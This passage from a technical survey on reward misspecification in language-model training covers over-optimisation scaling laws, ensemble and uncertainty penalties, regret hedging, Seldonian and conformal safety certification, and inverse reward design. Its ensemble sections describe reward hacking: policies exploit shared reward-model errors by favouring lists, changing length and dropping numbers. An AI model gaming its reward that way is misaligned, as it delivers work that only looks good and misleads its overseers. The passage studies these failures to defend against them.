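A penalty for leaving the reference policy applies equally to responses the reward model scores accurately and those it scores badly. If developers can estimate how uncertain each score is, they can be more cautious where the scores are unreliable. The linear programs described earlier can't handle all the responses a language model might give, and nobody can list every plausible setting of a neural network's weights. Researchers instead train a few reward models, or estimate the error of a single one, and adjust the reward or the penalty used in ordinary training.

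### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means optimising a reward model past the point where the true reward peaks. Researchers had often observed it, but human judgements were too expensive to measure it carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

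They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a known KL divergence from the original policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

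The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 responses, and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

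Random noise alone doesn't explain the decline in true reward. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A fall requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become less like the training data.

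*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that the loss from a wrong reward can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/τ, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy weights responses by exp(score/τ), so a score that is too high by 2 multiplies a response's weight by 7.4 at τ = 1 and by about 3,000 at τ = 0.25.

How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

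σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger K doesn't raise the limit. More data raises it very slowly. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37 percent.

The test used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

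Methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ in some random aspect of their training. If their errors differ as well, a response is less likely to get a high combined score because of one model's mistake. There are three common rules for combining the scores:

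- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score.
- **Mean minus a variance penalty:** the average score minus a constant times the variance of the scores.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and repeated this at three sizes. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on new comparisons from the same source. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Two reward models with similar accuracy on held-out comparisons may therefore lead to different policies.

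In the summarisation task, the largest of these reward models, alone or in ensembles, chose among sampled summaries. A separate, larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the original policy's 85.3 percent of the time for a single reward model, 87.3 percent for an ensemble that shared a pretraining run, and 90 percent for an ensemble with different pretraining runs. The rule for combining the ensemble's scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall.

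Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale, and training on comparisons doesn't ensure this. If one model adds 10 to its score for every response to a prompt, its score is never the lowest, so it has no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training objective that keeps the two scores in each comparison centred on zero.

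### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of

pessimistic reward = −β·log(average of exp(−reward/β))

The average is over the possible rewards for one response, such as the scores from an ensemble. The formula comes from a game in which an opponent can shift probability towards low rewards but incurs a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence from the original distribution. A very large β keeps the opponent from changing the distribution much, so the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the result approaches the minimum.

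If eight reward models give a response a score of 2 and two give it −2, the mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 1, the opponent raises the probability of the −2 score from 20 to 93 percent. This can change which response a trained policy produces more often. Suppose all ten models give a second response a score of 0.5, the reference policy produces both responses equally often, and τ is also 1. A policy trained on the mean reward then produces the disputed response twice as often as the second, while a policy trained on the pessimistic reward produces the second 2.6 times as often as the disputed one.

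The variance rule equals the formula exactly if the possible rewards are normally distributed, and the size of the penalty is then fixed at 1/(2β). But the scores here form two separate clusters. At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives −3.92, which is lower than any member's score. It would choose a response that all ten models score at −3 over this one, even though every model scores this one higher. (The usual estimate of variance from a sample, which divides by nine instead of ten, gives an even lower −4.49.)

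Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves one fewer number to choose. They acknowledge that the two needn't be equal, since the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves and β sets how much to distrust the rewards.

A second derivation in the same paper treats the choice of policy as Bayesian inference and arrives at β·log(average of exp(reward/β)), which raises the reward of uncertain responses rather than lowering it. In the example, this gives 1.78 at β = 1. Maximising expected return would ignore the uncertainty and use the mean, 1.2. The laws of probability alone therefore don't require pessimism. The argument for pessimism is that optimisation tends to select responses whose scores are too high, and the excess is likely to be largest where the scores are most uncertain.

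### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Training an ensemble and keeping it in memory is expensive. In 2024, Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a method that needs only one reward model. The method treats the model's features for each response, written as a vector e, as reliable and only their weights in the score as uncertain. The uncertainty of a score is

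b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where M summarises the features of all the training responses and b depends on the required confidence. A simple case has feature vectors of length 1 that all point in one of several perpendicular directions, and an M that starts at 1 in each direction. If 99 training responses point in the same direction as a new response, M is 100 in that direction and the uncertainty is 0.1b. If none do, it is b, or ten times as much.

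Their training method, Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), maximises the policy's lead over a set of reference responses under the worst plausible weights, with the usual KL penalty. Before that penalty, the worst-case lead is

predicted lead − b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the reference responses. The opponent chooses one set of weights for the whole policy, whereas separate penalties let it choose new weights for each response. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, each with an uncertainty of 1, and their feature vectors are perpendicular. Separate penalties average 1. A single set of weights can't be as wrong as possible about both, so the joint penalty is only 0.71, even before subtracting the reference responses. Subtracting them removes any uncertainty about features that the policy and the references have equally often.

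Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalising each response. AdvPO reduced over-optimisation in their tests on dialogue and summarisation, and evaluations with human assistance supported the improvement. However, the uncertainty formula assumes an infinitely wide neural network and can't account for missing features. Their 2024 preprint, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, lists tests on models of around 70 billion parameters as future work.

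### Variance-aware training

Uncertainty can also determine how far the policy moves on each response. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, maximise the estimated reward subject to

Σ variance × (new probability − default probability)² ≤ a fixed limit

where the sum is over all prompts and responses. A change in probability uses up more of the limit if the response's score is uncertain. The ordinary version gives every response the same weight. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with suitably matched limits, the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the ordinary one to end up worse than the default policy.

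Suppose two prompts are equally common, and each has two responses whose true rewards differ by 1. The estimate of this gap has a standard deviation of 3 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second. The ordinary method changes the probabilities in proportion to the estimated gaps. If the limits are tight enough to keep all probabilities between 0 and 1, it does worse than the default 26 percent of the time. The variance-aware method first divides each estimated gap by its variance, so it mostly changes the probabilities for the second prompt and does worse than the default only 2 percent of the time. In the paper's own example, which has three options, the figures are 39 and 0.15 percent.

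The guarantee compares two probabilities but doesn't limit either. It also assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and known variances. If the errors have a consistent direction, the method can make things worse. Suppose the second prompt's estimated gap is −1 on average instead of 1, still with a small standard deviation. The ordinary policy is then worse than the default 50 percent of the time, and the variance-aware policy is worse 97 percent of the time, because it gives more weight to the second prompt's incorrect estimate.

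To train language models, Banerjee and colleagues use the standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), but multiply each response's KL penalty term by the variance of its score. Their formula for the best policy under this penalty omits a constant that the exact solution subtracts from every score, so adding 10 to all scores would change the policy it gives. They trained 80 policies with each method for several combinations of language model and reward source. The variance-aware policies had more consistent true rewards. But in most of these tests, another language model gave a range of possible scores for each response, and the researchers defined the true reward as the middle of that range, which guaranteed that the errors averaged zero, as the theorem requires.

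### Hedging on regret

The methods so far protect the policy's reward or its lead over fixed responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead applies minimax regret, which compares the policy with the best one under the same possible reward. The paper's set of possible rewards contains every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the learned reward. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For each prompt, the condition reduces to a limit δ on the sum of the absolute errors in the responses' average scores.

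Suppose two responses have scores of 1 and 0.5, and the error budget is 1. An opponent attacking value subtracts 1 from the score of the more likely response. The best defence is to give both responses a probability of 50 percent, which guarantees an average reward of 0.25. An opponent attacking regret raises the score of a response that the policy doesn't choose often enough. The largest regret is then

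δ + (the highest value of score − δ × probability) − average score

| Probabilities | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The 75/25 split has the smallest possible regret. If the opponent raises the first score to 2, the best policy earns 2 and the split earns 1.625. If the opponent raises the second score to 1.5, the best policy earns 1.5 and the split earns 1.125. The regret is 0.375 in both cases, so the opponent gains nothing by switching targets.

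The two criteria also respond differently to the size of the budget. When the budget is below 0.5, which is the gap between the scores, both always choose the first response. At a budget of 0.6, hedging on value has already jumped to a 50/50 split, while hedging on regret gives 92/8. At a budget of 2, hedging on regret gives about 62/38.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, hedging on regret earns at least as much true reward as hedging on value. If the scores in the example are exactly right, hedging on regret earns 0.875 on average and hedging on value earns 0.75. But hedging isn't needed when the ranking is correct, since always choosing the first response earns 1. If the true rewards are the other way round, hedging on value earns 0.75, hedging on regret 0.625 and not hedging 0.5.

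In language model training, the hedge becomes a bonus added to the reward. The exact rule gives a bonus of δ to the response with the highest value of score − δ × probability. If the current split is 90/10, the values are 0.1 and 0.4, so the second response receives the bonus and training makes it more likely. Because training samples only a few of the possible responses, the practical version spreads the bonus smoothly over the sampled ones. It also increases the budget as the policy moves away from the original model. Complete responses have tiny probabilities, so it rescales the probabilities to sum to one within each sampled group. This version only approximates the exact rule, and the optimality result for the 75/25 split doesn't apply to it.

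In the main experiment, the policy was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. A stronger reward model, not used in the policy updates, evaluated it. The table shows each method's highest score during training, measured as an improvement over the original policy and averaged over five runs. GRPO is a version of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt.

| Method | Peak score from the stronger model | Training reward at that point |
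|---|---|---|
| Regret hedging, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret hedging, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Value hedging | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Value hedging did worse than no hedging, which supports the complaint that it is too pessimistic. Regret hedging's success depended on how it distributed the bonus, since the version that gives the whole bonus to one response scored below both GRPO and PPO. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune other settings. Reaching the peak score requires stopping training at the best moment, which a developer can't identify without access to the judge. Both ensembles scored below PPO here, although ensembles outperformed single reward models in experiments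 by Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Errors that ensemble members share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between members. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of independent members:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

where J is the actual number of members and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, four members are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no ensemble of any size is worth more than two. In tests with real reward models, four members were worth about 1.5.

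Optimisation makes the remaining error more serious. If errors have a standard deviation of 1 and roughly normal tails, selecting the highest-scoring of K responses inflates the chosen score by at most √(2·log K / n) on average, where n is the effective number of reward models. For 32 responses, this limit is 2.6 with one reward model and 2.1 with an ensemble of four whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. An infinitely large ensemble with the same correlation would reduce it only to 1.9.

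Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that the reward models in their ensembles shared, even when the models had different pretraining seeds. In the dialogue training data, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about 50 percent of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long when the ensemble rewarded general quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

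A variance penalty can't correct such errors, because the members don't disagree about them. If every member adds a point for using a list, the scores are the same as if people valued lists that much. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the scores can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly conclude that training on a large ensemble's mean approaches the result of training on the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but approaches the result of training on the biased reward if the members share a bias.

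Ensembles can still help. In a test with 120 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other rule for combining the models was reliably better than the mean. However, the small language model that wrote the attempts got only 3 percent of them right, so the test couldn't detect modest differences between the rules.

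### Errors in the uncertainty estimate

Even where ensemble members disagree, the amount of disagreement may be a poor measure of the error. If the spread of the scores is half the typical error, their variance is a quarter of what it should be, and so is the penalty. With five members and normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimated variance is 71 percent of the true variance. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to understate uncertainty far from the training data, which is where optimisation takes the policy.

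Training data usually record only which response a person chose, which makes calibration harder. A single choice looks the same whether 51 percent or 99 percent of people prefer that response. Hahami and colleagues recommend recording how strong each preference is and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the Brier score. They also suggest that the adjustable constant in the variance rule may work well in practice because it compensates for poor calibration. Fixing the constant at 1/(2β), as in their formula, removes that flexibility.

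### When another reward model is the judge

Most of the experiments in this section use a stronger reward model or another language model in place of human judgement, and the choice of judge can affect the conclusion. Eisenstein and colleagues used both a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as their ensembles and a general language model not trained on them. They found more reward hacking when they used the general model as the judge. A judge trained on the same data as the ensembles can share the errors that the policy has learned to exploit, and so overstate the policy's quality.

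Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the judges therefore tended to rank responses in opposite orders, and a change that raised one judge's score could easily lower the other's.

When researchers estimate each ensemble member's error by subtracting the judge's score from the member's score, any random mistake by the judge shifts all the estimates together and looks like an error that the members share. With two judges whose mistakes are independent, researchers can correct for this by estimating the members' errors once with each judge and calculating the covariance between the two sets of estimates. Afrin and Shihab used this method to derive a guaranteed upper limit on the error of a selected response. They tested it on mathematics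 problems, with an exact check of the answer as one of the judges. The limit was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of responses, and they calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

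## Testing a policy on fresh data before release

A developer can also train a policy by any method and then measure its harm on data that played no part in the training. Unlike a bound computed from a posterior, a guarantee based on such a test needs no prior over rewards and no model of how people choose. It does need a way to score harm, a limit on the average score, and a sample that resembles the policy's future use. The probability in the guarantee is ζ, the chance that the sample misleads. (Most papers on this subject write it as δ.)

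### The Seldonian procedure

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, call a learning algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if

P(the algorithm returns a policy whose average harm exceeds the limit) ≤ ζ

The probability is over the data, so ζ describes the algorithm and not any particular policy. The user defines the harm and sets the limit, and the designer of the algorithm has to make sure that the guarantee holds. A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

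1. Split the data into two parts. One of the paper's algorithms uses 20 percent for the first part and 80 percent for the second.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average harm.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

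The split matters because a search through many policies tends to find one that looks safe by luck. Suppose a program tries 100 policies on the same data, and each policy is slightly over the limit but has a 5 percent chance of looking safe. If those chances are independent, at least one policy looks safe 99 percent of the time. With separate test data, the developer tests only one policy, which the search could not have tailored to those data. The problem returns if the developer keeps adjusting a rejected policy and testing it again. A developer who wants up to ten attempts, each with new test data, can use ζ = 0.005 for each one to keep the total risk within 5 percent.

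If the algorithm finds no solution, the developer can keep the existing policy. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not be viable when there is no policy to fall back on. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets the guarantee, so an algorithm's usefulness depends on how often it returns something better.

### How much data the test needs

If harm scores lie between 0 and 1 and the n test samples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound

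average harm ≤ sample average + √(ln(1/ζ) / 2n)

which holds with probability at least 1 − ζ. At ζ = 0.05, ln(1/ζ) is about 3, so the margin for 1,000 samples is √(3/2,000), or about 0.039.

| Test samples | Margin at ζ = 0.05 | Margin at ζ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.163 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the sample average is 0.07. With 1,000 samples the bound is 0.109 and the policy fails, while with 10,000 it is 0.082 and the policy passes. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. Reducing ζ to a tenth of its value requires far fewer extra samples, since it raises the margin by only a third.

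Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of scores, which often makes it too cautious. Student's t-test uses the observed spread of the scores and assumes that their average is normally distributed. If 7 percent of 1,000 responses score 1 and the rest score 0, the t-test's margin is 0.013, so the policy would pass with the smaller sample. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. The approximation fails for rare harms. If none of the 1,000 responses is harmful, the scores have no spread, so the t-test gives a bound of zero. But a policy that does harm 0.3 percent of the time would produce such a sample in one test out of 20.

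With a ζ of 0.05, more than 5 percent of released policies can be unsafe. Suppose 100 developers each test a candidate, and 80 of the candidates are slightly over the limit. Each of these 80 has about a 5 percent chance of passing, so about four pass. If half of the 20 safe candidates also pass, about 4 of the 14 released policies exceed the limit.

### Harm measured from outcomes

Thomas and colleagues used a formula to calculate harm from outcomes in their two main experiments. The first experiment used records of 43,303 students to predict university grades from entrance exam scores. Harm was the difference between the average prediction errors for men and women. Three standard algorithms greatly overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. Two quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within 0.05 grade points with a probability of about 95 percent.

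The second experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The new policy was required not to make dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often returned policies that did, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data. Both experiments tested for a harm that the user had defined in advance. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

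### High-confidence constraints for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the procedure to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, extends Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both methods train a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm, using human comparisons for each. HC-RLHF then maximises helpfulness, with the usual KL penalty, subject to

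average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ

where τ is the limit on harm. Safe RLHF limits only the average. K is deliberately large: four times the t-test margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the final test. This makes the candidate more likely to pass.

The final test uses 4,000 held-out data points and ζ = 0.1, which gives a margin of only 2 percent of the cost's standard deviation. (The paper's pseudocode compares the bound with zero instead of τ, so as written it certifies a limit of zero even if the user asks for a stricter one.)

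Chittepu and colleagues trained three models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They first fine-tuned each on Alpaca, an open data set of instructions, and then trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, which records human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The baselines were Safe RLHF and the fine-tuned models without further training.

To measure how often the method returns an unsafe model, they ran it 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training samples and τ = 0. It returned a safe model every time. This is weak evidence for the guarantee, since a method with a failure rate of 9.5 percent would still produce 30 safe models in a row 5 percent of the time. Every candidate was already safe by this measure and passed the test, so the method never returned "No Solution Found" and the test had no effect on these results.

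A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, 72,000 training samples and stricter limits. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Chittepu and colleagues ran each setting once and note that one run is too few to establish a failure rate.

They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare answers to 100 new prompts. For Llama3.2-3B, it rated the HC-RLHF answer more harmless than the Safe RLHF answer in 46 percent of cases and less harmless in 29 percent. If the methods were equally harmless, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful in 55 percent of cases and less helpful in 30 percent.

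### The gap between the cost model and true harm

In HC-RLHF's safety test, the cost model scores every response. People contribute only the comparisons that train the cost model, so the certificate covers the average score and not the harm that people would find:

average true harm = average score + average error of the cost model

The test bounds only the first term. Suppose harm lies between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.10, and 10,000 responses have an average score of 0.05. With a margin of 0.012, the bound is 0.062, so the policy passes. But if 8 percent of the responses are fully harmful and the cost model scores them 0 while scoring the rest correctly, the true average is 0.13. A million samples would shrink the margin to 0.001 but would not reduce this error.

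Such errors are more likely after optimisation, because training can find harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless. The same cost model scores the test, so any such responses will look harmless there too, even on fresh prompts. The split protects against luck in the choice of prompts, but not against over-optimisation of the cost model.

The limit τ is also hard to interpret. Comparisons don't fix a score's zero point, so adding 5 to every cost would leave the comparisons unchanged but could turn a pass at τ = 0 into a failure. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so their training doesn't tie a score of zero to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

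A developer could instead have people score the test responses on a fixed scale. With 1,000 responses, Hoeffding's margin would be 0.039, and the certificate would cover human judgements directly. It would still not account for any harm that the judges overlook.

### Regulating a policy instead of rejecting it

A Seldonian algorithm can only accept or reject its candidate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead limit how far a new policy can depart from an existing one that is known to be safe. Their method needs both policies' probabilities but not the new policy's training process, so it also works on a policy that somebody else trained. The blended policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

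min(new probability, β × safe probability)

The blend is the safe policy when β is very small and the new policy when β is very large. A quantilizer limits the same ratio between new and trusted probabilities, but conformal policy control uses data on harm to choose the limit.

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Blend at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, low reward | 90% | 20% | 36% |
| Harmless, medium reward | 9% | 30% | 55% |
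| Harmful, high reward | 1% | 50% | 9% |

To choose β, a program uses records of the safe policy's actions and the harm they caused. It weights each record by the blend's probability of taking that action divided by the safe policy's, which is 9.1 for the harmful action here. It also adds an imaginary record with the worst possible harm and the largest weight. If 10 of 1,000 recorded actions were harmful, the weighted average harm is (91 + 9.1)/(1,000 + 9.1), or 0.099, so β = 5 is acceptable when the user's limit, α, is 0.10. With 100 records and one harmful action, the estimate would be 0.17, and β would have to be smaller. The program starts with a small β and raises it, stopping before the estimate exceeds α.

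The system can then sample from the blend without retraining. It draws actions from the new policy, always keeps either of the harmless ones, and keeps the harmful one 10 percent of the time. Whether it keeps an action depends only on the two policies' probabilities, so the system doesn't need to recognise harm as it acts. A user can later change α and reuse both policies.

### What the conformal guarantee averages over

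Prinster and colleagues prove that if harm lies between 0 and B,

average harm ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × instability

where the instability is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. With α = 0.10, B = 1 and an instability of 0.02, the bound is 0.118. The proof assumes that the starting policy really is safe and that the program calculates the weights exactly. Exact weights take too long to compute in practice, so the method approximates them, and the theorem does not strictly cover the approximate version.

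The average is over prompts, actions and the possible sets of records used to choose β. Suppose half of those sets lead to a policy with an average harm of 0.02, and the other half to one with 0.18. The overall average is 0.10, which is acceptable at α = 0.10 even though half of the policies exceed that level. A Seldonian guarantee with a limit of 0.10 and ζ = 0.05 would exclude this case. But it would allow a harm of 0.10 for 95 percent of the sets and 1 for the rest, which averages 0.145, above the conformal limit. Neither guarantee implies the other. Prinster and colleagues describe high-probability bounds as more conservative.

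Both guarantees average over prompts. A medical assistant could therefore meet a limit of 0.05 while giving harmful answers half the time to 10 percent of patients, as long as its answers to everyone else were harmless. For this reason, Prinster and colleagues consider their guarantee more informative about whether to deploy a policy than about whether a particular action is safe.

### Experiments with conformal control

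The experiment closest to everyday chatbot use tested a related method that filters claims instead of regulating a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The method removed claims below a confidence threshold to limit the average share of false claims among those that remained. Raising the threshold can increase this share. If an answer has four claims and the only false one has the highest confidence, removing the other three raises the false share from 25 to 100 percent. Earlier conformal methods required that harm never increase as the threshold rises.

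Across 25 random splits of the data, the new method held the share of false claims at or below each target from 0.5 to 10 percent. It kept at least as many true claims as the other methods, including Learn Then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo decided which claims were true by comparing them with reference answers, some of which a language model had written, so these results have the same gap as HC-RLHF's certificate.

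Prinster and colleagues tested conformal policy control itself on three other kinds of task, where formulas or artificial rules defined the violations:

- **Choosing training data:** A program selected records to learn from in three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It kept violations at the 20 percent target, and sometimes made better predictions than without the control.
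- **Designing sequences:** A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in an artificial version of molecule design. Without control, over 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the rules. With control, the rate followed the chosen limit. Limits above 60 percent gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the program wasted fewer trials on impossible sequences.
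- **Searching for a maximum:** With a limit of 40 percent, the controlled search stayed well below it at all three settings tested, while the ordinary search exceeded it. Rewards were similar or better with the control.

These tests support the claim that the method can control a measurable violation, but they don't cover harmful advice or other harms that are hard to score.

### When prompts change after release

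All these guarantees assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose 1 percent of test prompts ask for dangerous help, with an average harm of 0.6, and the other prompts have an average harm of 0.02. The overall average is 0.026. With 10,000 samples and ζ = 0.05, the bound is typically about 0.038, so the policy passes at a limit of 0.05. If dangerous requests rise to 10 percent of prompts after release, the average rises to 0.078, although the policy hasn't changed.

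Chittepu and colleagues warn that rare harmful prompts may become common and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. A developer who can limit how much the mix of prompts changes can still give a weaker guarantee. If harm scores lie between 0 and 1, replacing 9 percent of the prompts with other kinds can raise the average score by at most 0.09, so the bound in this example would rise from 0.038 to 0.128. The developer has no such limit if users can search freely for prompts that cause harm.

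Conformal policy control corrects for changes in how the system chooses actions, because the probability of each action is known under both policies, but it does not correct for changes in the prompts. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring the prompts and recalibrating when they change. They also mention a 2022 Seldonian method by Giguere and colleagues whose guarantee still holds when the demographic make-up of the population changes.

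## Repairing a wrong reward function or policy

A failed safety test shows that a policy is unacceptable, but it doesn't show what to change. The developer can reinterpret the reward, correct it with new comparisons, learn a new one, or keep it and restrict the policy. These options need different data and suit different mistakes.

### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design suits a reward that worked in the environments its designer had in mind but may fail elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training:

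P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the proxy's policy in training)

The number β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate w for the true weights. If φ holds the feature counts that the proxy's policy collects in training,

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β·w·φ) / Z(w)

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave every route a high return would look well supported no matter what the designer wrote.

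Suppose a robot can reach its target over six cells of dirt or four cells of grass, and each step has a reward of −1. The true reward may also subtract 1 per cell of grass, 10 per cell of lava, both, or neither. The training map has no lava. The designer writes a proxy that penalises grass and ignores lava, so the robot takes the dirt route, which has a true return of −6. The grass route has a true return of −8 if the true reward penalises grass and −4 if not. With β = 1, and the four possible true rewards also used as the possible proxies, the probabilities change as follows.

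| Possible true reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises grass and lava | 25% | 44% |
| Penalises grass only | 25% | 44% |
| Penalises lava only | 25% | 6% |
| Penalises neither | 25% | 6% |

The proxy is strong evidence about grass but none about lava, which doesn't occur in training.

On a new map, crossing two cells of lava saves the robot four steps. If lava has a 50 percent probability of being harmful, the expected penalty is 10, so even a robot that maximises its average return goes around the lava. But if the robot starts with a 10 percent probability that lava is harmful, the training map does not change this probability. The expected penalty is only 2, so the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst reward in a sample from the posterior.

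Worst-case planning needs a common zero point for the rewards it compares, since adding a constant to the features can change which plan it chooses. In tests, measuring each reward against the feature counts from training worked best. Taking the worst reward separately at each step is more conservative than taking it once for the whole route, but it worked much better. A likely reason is that the sample of rewards was small, and the whole-route version protects against several dangerous terrains only if one sampled reward penalises all of them.

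Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. One shortcut is to use a sample of proxies. Another is to find the proxy's best behaviour in training, treat it as β demonstrations, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

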